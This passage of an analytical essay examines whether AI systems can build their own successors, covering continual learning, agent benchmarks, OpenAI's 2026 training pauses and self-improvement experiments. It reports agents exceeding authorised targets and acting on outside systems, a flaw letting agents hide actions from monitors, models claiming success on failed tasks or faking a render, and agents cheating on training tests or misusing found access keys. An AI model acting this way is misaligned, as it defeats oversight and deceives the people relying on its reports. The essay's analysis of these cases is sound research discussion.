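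Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took nearly the opposite view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He thinks broad training and long context windows may be enough without any continual learning. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and he considers longer windows an engineering problem. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. When Patel asked how soon an AI could match a human editor with six months on the job, Amodei guessed one to three years. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports a bolder prediction from his colleague Sholto Douglas, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The experiments published that year fall well short of that prediction.

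Amodei's best evidence was that Anthropic's engineers seldom complain that Claude hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the codebase is an external memory that a model can read in minutes. He remained sceptical that AI would change the world hugely without learning on the job. AI research lies somewhere between coding and video editing, because the code and results are in files but much of the judgement about what to try next isn't.

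Other optimists expect more from notes. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer context windows will make a simple form of continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. But it also reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up notes irrelevant to the conversation.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that notes can't replace changes to a model's weights, even in principle. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, from March 2026, he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He imagines a model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, which is given a linear algebra textbook in its context window and asked to extend the subject. Byrnes predicts that it would fail because the concepts build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires first understanding matrices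 and their multiplication. A language model processes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many such steps it can take before producing the next word. A human student can spend weeks on the early chapters until her brain has changed and the later ones make sense. The model's weights stay the same, so it processes the textbook, and any notes it has added, "with fresh eyes" every time.

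Nobody has run this experiment. One commenter objected that a model can get past the limit on steps by writing intermediate conclusions and reading them back, and that with enough training it might learn to write explanations its own early layers can absorb quickly. Byrnes answered that such explanations are just more textbook material. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this. More importantly for a seed AI, the commenter added that AI research already has well-developed concepts, and that there may be many improvements left that require hardly any new ones.

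Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 by working out the rules of unfamiliar games without changing its weights. That is more than looking up facts, but each game is far shallower than linear algebra, so the result doesn't settle the dispute either. Byrnes does expect somebody to invent real continual learning eventually, as a learning algorithm that changes the weights. He says that if software collected a model's experience and retrained the model in a loop, the learning would come from that software. He leaves open whether such a system would work.

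### A chain of models that learns

Developers already run a slow version of that loop. A model works for some months, and its successor trains on a selection of the records it leaves. Learning therefore continues from one model to the next, even though no individual model learns after release. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how models could take over the whole cycle of collecting and selecting data, training on it and evaluating the result. Parts of this cycle are routine. In the FineWeb-Edu project, for example, a language model rated web pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on its ratings chose which pages to keep for training other models.

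A worked example can compare the chain with a model that learns in use. All of its figures are assumptions. A laboratory's research agents learn lessons at a steady rate through a year of 360 days, and the laboratory can pass them on in one of two ways:

- It updates the agents' weights every night, which costs 10,000 dollars including tests. Each update captures the day's lessons but destroys 0.5 per cent of the older ones.
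- It trains a new generation every 120 days on all the records so far. Training and testing take 30 days and cost 5 million dollars. The records contain 60 per cent of the lessons, and the successor learns 80 per cent of those.

When lessons are passed on by training a new generation, a lesson waits an average of 60 days for the next training run and another 30 for that run to finish. The successor gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent of the lessons. With nightly updates, 0.995³⁶⁰, or about 16 per cent, of the first day's lessons survive the year.

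| | Nightly updates | New generation every 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | Under a day | 90 days |
| Cost per year | 3.6 million dollars | 15 million dollars |
| Share of the year's first lessons still usable at the end | 16% | 48% |

Nightly updating is faster and cheaper than the chain, but it preserves less because its small losses compound. The chain loses more at each step, but each generation starts again from the full records. Nightly updates would preserve as much only if each one destroyed no more than about 0.2 per cent of what the model had learned before. In O'Neill and colleagues' test of ten later facts, small models lost up to 7 or 8 per cent with each new fact, even with varied examples. However, those models had no replay, and a laboratory could combine many lessons in one update.

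The cost comparison makes nightly updating look better than it should, because a company that would train a new generation anyway pays extra only for preparing the records.

The 90-day delay matters less if agents can use notes in the meantime. The lessons that never reach the records are a more serious loss. Patel reports that Claude Code often undid an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the session summary left out the reason for it. A laboratory can avoid some of this by training on full transcripts. This also gives the chain an advantage over a file of notes, because a successor that trains on a hundred thousand experiments may pick up patterns that no earlier model put into words. Aschenbrenner hoped AI systems would acquire a senior researcher's intuition this way.

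This requires many records. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that present models know concepts like the Transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When an AI system invents an equally important technique, no such material exists, and adding a few papers to the next training run won't make up for the lack. The system would have to generate a large and varied collection of examples itself, and a successor may learn less from training mostly on machine-written text. Forethought calls this extra burden a "paradigm tax". Because of it, the chain transmits routine lessons better than the new ideas that a seed needs most. Forethought expects the tax to slow AI progress without stopping it.

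A chain can gather records from thousands of copies at once, which gives it more experience than a person could get in a career. But Patel expects diminishing returns. He thinks each of the first thousand copies doing consulting work would learn a great deal, but doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed. Some critics also deny that the chain solves the real problem. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a case in which Anthropic adds successful Claude Code sessions to the training of each month's new model. The essay accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents, but does not count it as continual learning. A customer whose business has peculiar rules would still have to explain them until some later model happened to learn them.

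For a seed AI, the interval between training runs matters more than the definition. In a reply to Patel, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, described its scenario for the change. Developers add a training run on recent experience every week and eventually every day, and later replace this crude method with more elegant ones. If the interval kept shrinking without more forgetting, the chain of models would gradually become a model that learns on the job.

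### Whether inventing continual learning requires it

Several of Patel's critics think the missing method will come from AI research done by AI. The *AI 2027* co-author expected automated research to speed up progress so much that an invention that seems due in 2032 would arrive years earlier, and gave a 50% chance of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, guessed that AI research would be fully automated before AI systems could learn on the job from as few examples as the best humans. If so, a system without this ability could build one that has it, as the builder argument requires.

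The dependency test applies directly here, with continual learning as the missing ability M. Much of the work appears not to need M. A model's weights already contain the published methods. The experiments can start small, since O'Neill and colleagues ran theirs on a single chip or a group of eight. Feedback is automatic and fast, because a program can test the updated model on old and new facts and count the right answers. Anthropic's experiment with a measurable gap showed that agents do well on this kind of research. A change like the one-line correction to Adam is small enough for an agent to find in a few days of trials.

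M joins the list when a method that works for twenty facts has to work for six months of experience in a large model. Each trial then takes weeks or months, and the builder has to learn from the failures which line of research to give up. Turing Post describes a discouraging study of agents that trained other models. Over 1,338 attempts, the agents completed 5,111 training runs and more than doubled average scores, from 10.4 to 23.0 per cent. But they settled into small adjustments, even when people steered them to a different method at the start. Giving them two to eight times as much computing power for reasoning made almost no difference on the hardest tasks. Builders like these might refine replay for years without finding a new kind of learning.

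Forethought is more hopeful about the move from small tests to real work. It argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks don't. For example, a network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games. Forethought concludes that a learning algorithm invented entirely inside a data centre should also work outside it. But its examples are a biased sample, because people remember the algorithms that transferred and have forgotten many that didn't.

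Such a project would require learning over several years, but that learning can be spread across successive models. The builder in the second year can be a successor trained on the first year's failed experiments, provided the records include the reasons they failed. At present, people supply most of this continuity by choosing what goes into the next training run and deciding which methods to abandon. With their help, a chain of frozen models could plausibly act as a partial seed and invent continual learning. A strict seed would also have to run the training loop itself and recognise when a whole approach had failed, and the agents in these experiments rarely recognised such failures.

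## Using tools in the open world

A strict seed that ran its own training loop would have to start jobs on a cluster, pay for chips and deal with suppliers. An agent does such work one command at a time. The model reads a description of the current situation, such as a screenshot or a reply from a database, and writes a command. The harness executes the command and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next one. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches the step limit.

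Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task from AutomationBench, a test of office work in a simulated company. (Zapier sells software that connects business applications.) A colleague announces that the company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp and asks the agent to mark it as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains three companies with nearly that name. The spreadsheet of exchange rates has an old rate and a new one. The rule about whom to notify is in an email, and it requires a second message if the customer has an urgent support case open. There is such a case, but it's on the parent company's account. None of these steps is hard, but the agent fails the task if it skips any.

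### Outside the test

Real work often lacks the advantages of this simulation. The simulated company contains everything the agent needs, and six automatic checks immediately show whether it succeeded. If it failed, Zapier can restore the company and run the task again.

Outside a test, the person giving instructions may not have decided exactly what they want, and the agent has to notice this and ask. Feedback may come months later or never. For example, a supplier who finds an email rude may stop replying without explaining why. People also react to what the agent does, so the same approach may work once and fail the next time.

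Some mistakes can't be undone. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, describes one that uploaded a software project but left a secret access key in the files. Deleting the key afterwards would not help if somebody had already copied it.

An agent also has to stay within what it is authorised to do, and software doesn't enforce all of those limits. For example, a password may work even though nobody meant the agent to use it. OpenAI tested whether models respect such limits when a hacking task is difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI was testing its own models on one kind of task.

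### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because small errors add up. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that any uncorrected mistake spoils the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then

pⁿ

On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 318 steps per task. An agent that got 99 per cent of steps right would complete a task of that length only about 4 per cent of the time. It would need to average no more than about one mistake in 460 steps to have an even chance of success.

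Catching mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. If the agent makes errors at a rate e and repairs a share c of them, the rate of lasting errors falls to e(1 − c). With an error rate of 1 per cent, the results for 318 steps are:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Half | 20% |
| Nine in ten | 73% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 97% |

An agent can correct a wrong figure in its own spreadsheet, but it can't take back an email that has already given the figure to a customer. It therefore needs to check irreversible steps before taking them.

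Agents have done little checking of this kind. All the models analysed in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovery and repair. Agents also often fail to notice that they have failed. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) found that Opus 4.7 completed only 9.9 per cent of tasks and reported success on 72 per cent of the tasks it failed. Even if it also reported every real success, it had completed only about 13 per cent of the tasks it reported as successful.

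A second agent can catch some of these errors. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a critic agent that inspects each piece of work as a demanding client would and sends it back until it passes or the budget runs out. The center found that this improved the results.

The formula is a simplification, because some steps are much harder than others and one misunderstanding can cause many mistakes. The evidence on longer tasks is mixed. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But the Center for AI Safety found no such decline in the Remote Labor Index, its collection of freelance projects. The models can finish hours' worth of coding in minutes, but transcribing music, which a professional does quickly, is still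 too hard for them. Length probably matters most when each step depends on earlier ones, and OSWorld 2.0 selected its tasks for that quality.

### What current agents can complete

Scores on these tests have risen quickly, but they measure different things:

| Test and measure | Earlier best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks fully completed | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) | 41.7% (Claude Fable 5.1, with modified tasks and grading) |
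| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 54.8% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, offline tasks only) |
| AutomationBench, tasks fully completed | 9.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026) | 56.3% (Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, projects as good as a professional's | 2.5% (best agent at launch, 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, 2026) |

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow written guidelines, find receipts among emails and bank records, recover employee details from an old report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives halfway through. The grader makes about 27 checks per task. Full completion means passing all of them, while the partial score is the average share passed.

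Astra's 72.6 per cent is a partial score, so comparing it with Opus 4.8's 20.6 per cent would greatly exaggerate the progress. Two other systems with partial scores in the seventies completed less than half of the tasks. An agent from the company Simular got a partial score of 73.0 per cent and completed 28.25 per cent of tasks, according to the results site Steel.dev. Fable 5.1 got a partial score of 77.9 per cent and completed 41.7 per cent, but Anthropic had changed the tasks and grading. Both companies reported their own results. The two partial scores differ by only 5 points while the completion rates differ by 13, so Astra's partial score is a poor guide to how many tasks it would finish.

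Companies still publish scores that include partial credit. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that this comparison also used partial credit.

AutomationBench gives no partial credit in its official score. Astra completed 41.4 per cent of its tasks in September, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reported 56.3 per cent two months later. The best scores among earlier models ranged from 39 per cent in human resources to 68 per cent in operations. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, *AutomationBench-AA*, in which the score is the share of objectives a model meets without breaking a rule. Neon scores 79.3 per cent on this version, and 94 per cent if rule violations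 don't count. Neon therefore usually did what the task required but sometimes broke the rules.

Some of the rise on AutomationBench may come from practice on similar tasks, since Zapier has published 600 that developers can use for reinforcement learning. Zapier calculates the official scores on separate, private tasks, so models can't have memorised the answers, but they may have become used to this kind of simulated company. OpenAI says Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. Neither AutomationBench nor OSWorld 2.0 provides much evidence about this, because agents can't ask anyone a question in the first and only 6 tasks require them to in the second.

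The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected real freelance commissions, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, there are 240 projects, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or over 25 hours each on average. People judge whether a client would accept the result. Fable 5's score of 15.8 per cent is about six times the best score at launch. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent.)

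The human judges proved necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but it then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture, supposedly of that model, that it had made with an image generator. To detect this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which AI judges do as poorly as AI workers.

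Even a high score on the index would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. Somebody has already found the client, agreed on the brief and gathered the files.

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can manage a long series of decisions. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a virtual vending machine business. Google reports that Neon has the highest score, $16,843. The score is an amount of money, so it has no pass mark and can't be compared with the percentages in the table. A bad decision is also less risky than in a real business, because nobody loses anything.

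### Which building work reaches outside the laboratory

A model that builds successors doesn't need to be good at everything these tests measure. Most work on architecture and training code, and much of the infrastructure work, happens on the laboratory's own computers, where an agent can read the error messages and undo its mistakes. The Hindustan Times article describes infrastructure work as connecting and debugging layers of software bought from other companies and adjusting the starting settings of a training run, and reports that an AI system can already do much of this with little supervision.

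Obtaining data can be very different, as in the article's example of negotiating for undigitised scientific papers. Suppose an archive has the papers in boxes. The agent first has to find out who owns the rights, which may mean tracing several publishers and the heirs of dead authors. It then has to make an offer without knowing what the archivist wants, and she may care more about damage to the papers than about money. Somebody has to sign a contract, and a scanning firm has to collect the boxes. The archivist may refuse weeks later without giving a reason, and the agent can't take back a clumsy first letter.

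A laboratory can do most of this work. Its staff can negotiate and sign, while the model drafts letters and checks the scans. The laboratory also still has the data it used for the current model, so a successor rarely depends on one archive. Negotiation would matter more if further progress required data that nobody has collected yet, such as recordings of how experts work.

Computing clusters require buildings, electricity and chips, which managers must arrange long before a training run begins. A model in a large laboratory starts with a cluster that people have already paid for. The model can monitor the machines and work out which part has failed, but a technician has to replace it. Adding capacity would require new contracts with suppliers, which people would also negotiate.

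The other stages fit the same pattern. Laboratories pay outside companies to build practice environments, and laboratory staff manage those contracts. Laboratories can also bring in outside evaluators for safety checks. Testing with real users is easier for a laboratory that already sells a product, because customers will try a new model in ways that no tester thought of. The builder needs only the records of this use, provided that the company decides to release the model and the customers' agreements allow the records to be used.

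A reasoning model in a well-equipped laboratory could therefore be a partial seed without being good at open-world tool use. A strict seed would have to do the outside work itself, including signing contracts, which a model can't currently do in its own name.

### The training pauses of 2026

The people who supply the chips can also withhold them. AI agents took unauthorised actions on outside organisations' systems in 2026, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. It paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Training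 resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The pauses are good evidence that people still control this part of the process. A model can't train a successor on a cluster the laboratory has stopped, however much of the research it does. But the decision to pause belonged to a company that loses ground to competitors while it waits, and the second pause lasted only 11 days.

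People also have to notice a problem before they can stop it. In October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also used AI to decide when it was safe to resume. Teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found several previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. This resembles the situation that worries Conitzer, in which people approve the process because an AI argued that it was safe. An important difference is that engineers can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it, though they have no similar way to confirm that the agents found every flaw.

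### Practising in a simulated world

When OpenAI resumed training, it barred internet access. This makes training safer, but agents then have to learn about the outside world from simulations. A model might build those simulations itself, with invented companies and customers, and train its successor in them. The dependency test, with open-world tool use as the missing ability M, can show whether this would work.

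The builder does not need to be good at running an office to get several items on the list. It can write the simulated applications, because they are ordinary programs, and the laboratory provides chips and permission. Models have already helped invent the tasks. Shepard and Salimans used three models to generate tasks for AutomationBench, starting from the patterns of real customers' workflows. They also trained models on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which exposed ways to earn credit without doing the work. They used these findings to tighten the scoring.

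Realistic tasks are harder to produce. OSWorld 2.0 also used a language model to propose tasks, but many involved unrealistic documents or strung together unrelated operations. Some had scoring rules that an agent could exploit, because the design did not account for other valid solutions. Trained human annotators produced about 90 per cent of the final tasks. Newer models may write better tasks, but a model that misunderstands how an office works will build that misunderstanding into its simulation.

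Engineers who can't fly can still build a good flight simulator because they have measurements from real flights. A model that simulates the archivist has no such measurements. It might invent one who haggles over the price, and the successor would then become very good at haggling. But a real archivist who was worried about her boxes might end the conversation if the successor started to haggle.

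The builder also needs a way to find out whether skills learned in the simulation work elsewhere. *AssetForge* (2026) generates practice tasks for business agents. It evaluates the agents on AutomationBench, which other people designed, and checks that none of the practice tasks resemble the test tasks. But AutomationBench is also a simulation, so a good result there wouldn't show how the agents would deal with real people.

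For software with stable rules, M is not on the list, and the step can succeed. For dealings with people, the builder needs records of how people actually respond, such as years of correspondence with suppliers or users' corrections to an agent's work. An established laboratory has many such records. A builder without them would need M to collect them, because it would have to deal with suppliers and users itself.

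## Experiments in which AI systems modify or train AI systems

So far the evidence has mostly concerned the separate skills a builder needs, such as running an experiment or recovering from a mistake. Since 2025, researchers have also tested the building work itself by having AI systems change their own harness, rewrite algorithms and training code, train other models, and run whole research projects. In all these experiments, people set the goal and chose the test for whether a change was an improvement. The experiments differ in how deep the changes went and in whether the improved system then did the next round of building.

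### Agents that rewrite their own harness

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with trials. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple coding agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, but the rest of the agent was a Python program, which the agent could edit. Each round went as follows:

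1. A search procedure picks a parent from an archive of working agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

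After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Most of the changes that helped were practical, such as letting agents view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one.

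Each new agent could build others, which improved the results. When the original agent made all the modifications, scores rose early in the run but soon levelled off. Keeping an archive of earlier agents also helped. In the SWE-bench run, two changes lowered the score at first, but later agents on the same branch outperformed all their predecessors. A version that kept only the latest agent did worse, because one bad change made the next improvement harder.

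The harness improvements the agent found also helped models other than the one it ran on. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code scored 19.0 per cent and the evolved code scored 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent.

This is a real but small case of a system improving itself. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its weights frozen, wrote the changes in all 80 rounds, so the loop could only make better use of the ability the model already had. Each round produced a new agent, and many of these were siblings on different branches, so there were fewer than 80 generations. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work a system that can also rewrite its own training program and update the model.

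Two successors described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also change only the harness. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools during a task.

### An improver that edits its own method

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change one important part of itself, the human-written procedure for turning test logs into a proposal for modifying the agent, and that procedure suited only coding. The design also depended on higher-scoring agents being better at modifying themselves. This is plausible for coding, because editing an agent is programming, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would be no better at editing its own code.

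Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed the fixed procedure. A hyperagent is a single program with a part that does tasks and a part that proposes changes, and it can edit both. The researchers tried it on two tasks besides coding. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In the other, it designs the reward for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs of 100 rounds:

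| Task | First agent | Best agent, with a fixed improver | Best agent, with a self-editing improver | Human design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting acceptance | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Designing rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

The zeros exaggerate the gain. The first agent failed at predicting acceptance because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from fixing the format. The human design is a fairer comparison. At predicting acceptance, the hyperagents' lead over it could be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for their score runs from 0.590 to 0.750. At designing rewards, the lead is small, but the whole interval, from 0.355 to 0.436, lies above the human design's 0.348. On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot test.

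The more important question for a seed AI is whether the improver got better at improving. To measure this, the researchers froze an improver, let it produce k new agents for a fresh task, and calculated

imp@k = (score of the best new agent) − (score of the starting agent)

The new task was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. With k = 50, the original improver gained 0.0, while hyperagents that had evolved on conference papers and robots gained 0.630. Transferring only the part that proposes changes produced a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the part that does tasks produced a gain of 0.100. The evolved improver had evidently learned something general, since it had never worked on mathematics before.

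Here too, the original agent started at zero because of the format of its answers. The measure may partly reflect whether an improver notices and fixes a basic fault, which would help explain the abrupt difference. The advantage also shrank when both kinds of improver could keep editing themselves. After 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance.

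### A builder that gave itself a memory

The first hyperagent could look up its predecessors' code and scores, but it had nowhere to keep explanations or plans. Later hyperagents added storage for both to their own code. One new component recorded each generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising, and another stored conclusions for use in later rounds.

One stored note contained a comparison of two earlier agents and a recommendation to combine their strengths. Agent 55 had judged 63 per cent of papers correctly but rejected too many, while agent 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced. When a later agent accepted 94 per cent of papers and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent, the hyperagent recorded that a recent change had gone too far, then wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

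The hyperagents' memory was the closest any of these experiments came to a model supplying its own missing capability, because the builder itself could use the notes in the next round. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-5 designed memory systems for agents that played games. Stored lessons like the hyperagents' notes made Wang and colleagues' agents perform worse, but a hyperagent gets a new score after each change, which gives it a chance to discover that a lesson was wrong.

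The memory is still external, and the model had to read it again each time. Zhang and colleagues also infer that the memory was important by examining the evolved code. Comparing hyperagents with and without it would be better evidence that it caused the gains.

### A store of knowledge that the model revises

Recursa, a system from Alibaba's research arm, changes less of itself. It revises a store of instructions, reusable procedures called skills, and notes on past attempts, but leaves the harness and the model unchanged. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Recursa*, tested it on 250 research tasks set in a fictional law firm with 46 clients and more than 9,000 files. An answer succeeds only if it satisfies every point on a checklist.

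The same model does the legal work and revises the store. It first surveys the files and practises on tasks it made up. It then works through 150 training tasks, diagnoses its failures and edits the store. It keeps an edit only if the edit fixes failures without breaking tasks that already succeeded. Several copies of the model do this at the same time for different areas of law, and another copy merges their edits.

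On the remaining 100 tasks, the success rate rose from 30 to 55 per cent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35 to 46 per cent with Qwen3.8-Flash. The average share of checklist points rose much less, from 80.0 to 84.1 per cent with DeepSeek and from 83.2 to 84.4 per cent with Qwen. Recursa therefore mostly learned to complete answers that were already nearly right.

In one task, the agent had to find the firm's latest signed takeover agreement with a "no-shop" clause, which stops the seller from looking for other buyers. At first, the agent accepted only clauses with that heading and chose a deal from May 2025. After learning, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", and found a later deal from June. A new lawyer might learn this from a colleague's correction.

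Dividing the work was essential, since a single copy that revised the store for all 150 tasks reached only 43 per cent with DeepSeek's model and 37 per cent with Qwen's. The reported scores come from the second of five versions of the store for DeepSeek's model and the first for Qwen's, so more rounds apparently didn't help much.

The notes also guide the model when it next revises the store, so they slightly change how it makes improvements as well as how it does its tasks. But people designed the store and the routine for updating it, so the model had a lasting memory from the start and learned to fill it well. Zhu and colleagues say they are working on extending the method to the harness and the model, and they expect the store to supply training data for the model.

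### Better algorithms and faster training code

A system can also contribute to its successors by improving the programs that people use to build them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, does this by improving algorithms. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the new version, and the search continues from there. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a faster method of multiplying matrices among AlphaEvolve's results.

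Neural networks spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication, so such a discovery could make training cheaper. But it doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next one, because the search edits the algorithm and leaves the model that proposes the edits unchanged. For the discovery to contribute to self-improvement, somebody would have to use it in training that model's replacement.

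Anthropic measures a similar skill every time it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

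This is strong evidence that the newer model is very good at the task, but Anthropic doesn't report how much faster a person could make the code in a week. The original code must also have been quite inefficient if one person could quadruple its speed in a day. Experts have presumably given a laboratory's main training code far more attention, so a model would find less to improve in it.

The growth in the speed-up from 3 to 52 shows how one skill used in building AI improved from model to model. It did not come from a chain of self-improvement, because each model was given the same exercise separately and Anthropic's staff trained the better models in between, with increasing help from Claude.

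### Agents that train small models

To give a model different abilities, a builder has to change the training, because faster code only produces the same model sooner. Full training runs are too expensive for most experiments, so researchers usually test agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

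In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent receives a small raw model, a test on which to improve the model's score, and ten hours on one powerful chip. The agent must find or create the training data, choose a method, run the training and decide which version to submit.

*EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that had to improve a Google base model with 4 billion parameters on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The agent read the evaluation program, inspected possible sources of data and trained a first version, which scored zero in a small trial. It traced the score to the format of the answers, changed the format of the training examples and trained again. It then compared versions saved at different points in training and submitted the best. The process took 50 steps.

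The finished model scored 30.1 per cent, while guessing among the four possible answers to each question would score about 25. The agent had carried out the whole procedure and repaired its own mistake, but the model it produced had gained hardly any scientific knowledge.

When *PostTrainBench* appeared in March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results, from November, for one of the raw models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

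| Who did the post-training | Weighted average of seven tests | Calling software functions | School mathematics | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (raw model) | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 51.5% | 37.2% |
| Alibaba's staff | 44.8% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 49.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the performance gap between the raw model and Alibaba's version. How much of this is progress since March is unclear, because the March averages cover more than one raw model. Sol beat Alibaba's staff at teaching the model to call software functions, where a program can easily check the output. Compared with the staff, it did worst at teaching the model to handle open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer.

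The agents have an advantage in this comparison because they can tune a separate copy of the model for each test, while Alibaba's version has to handle every task. But Alibaba had far more time and hardware than the agents' ten hours and one chip.

Some agents cheated by training the model on the test questions, or by downloading a version that somebody had already post-trained and submitting it as their own. Others found access keys for commercial models and used them without permission to generate data. If a builder cheated this way when making its own successor, the successor would be less capable than its high score suggested.

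These agents add abilities that the raw model lacks, as it can barely answer a question. But the agents already have those abilities, and the methods for teaching them are well established. The agents are also far more capable than the small model they train, so that model can't take over the building. A forgetful model that builds a successor with a memory would differ in both respects.

### Four rounds on a larger model

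An agent training a small model can fail and try again many times, but training a larger one takes so much compute that the agent gets only a few attempts. Shi and colleagues at Amazon designed a system to work within this limit. The system post-trained Nemotron, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion weights, for a public competition in solving logic puzzles.

In each of four rounds, eight copies of an agent started from the same training program, which a person had prepared and checked. One copy served as a baseline to show how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as altering the mix of training data or the training schedule. Another agent then compared the results and wrote the plan for the next round, including a growing list of ideas not worth trying again.

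| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
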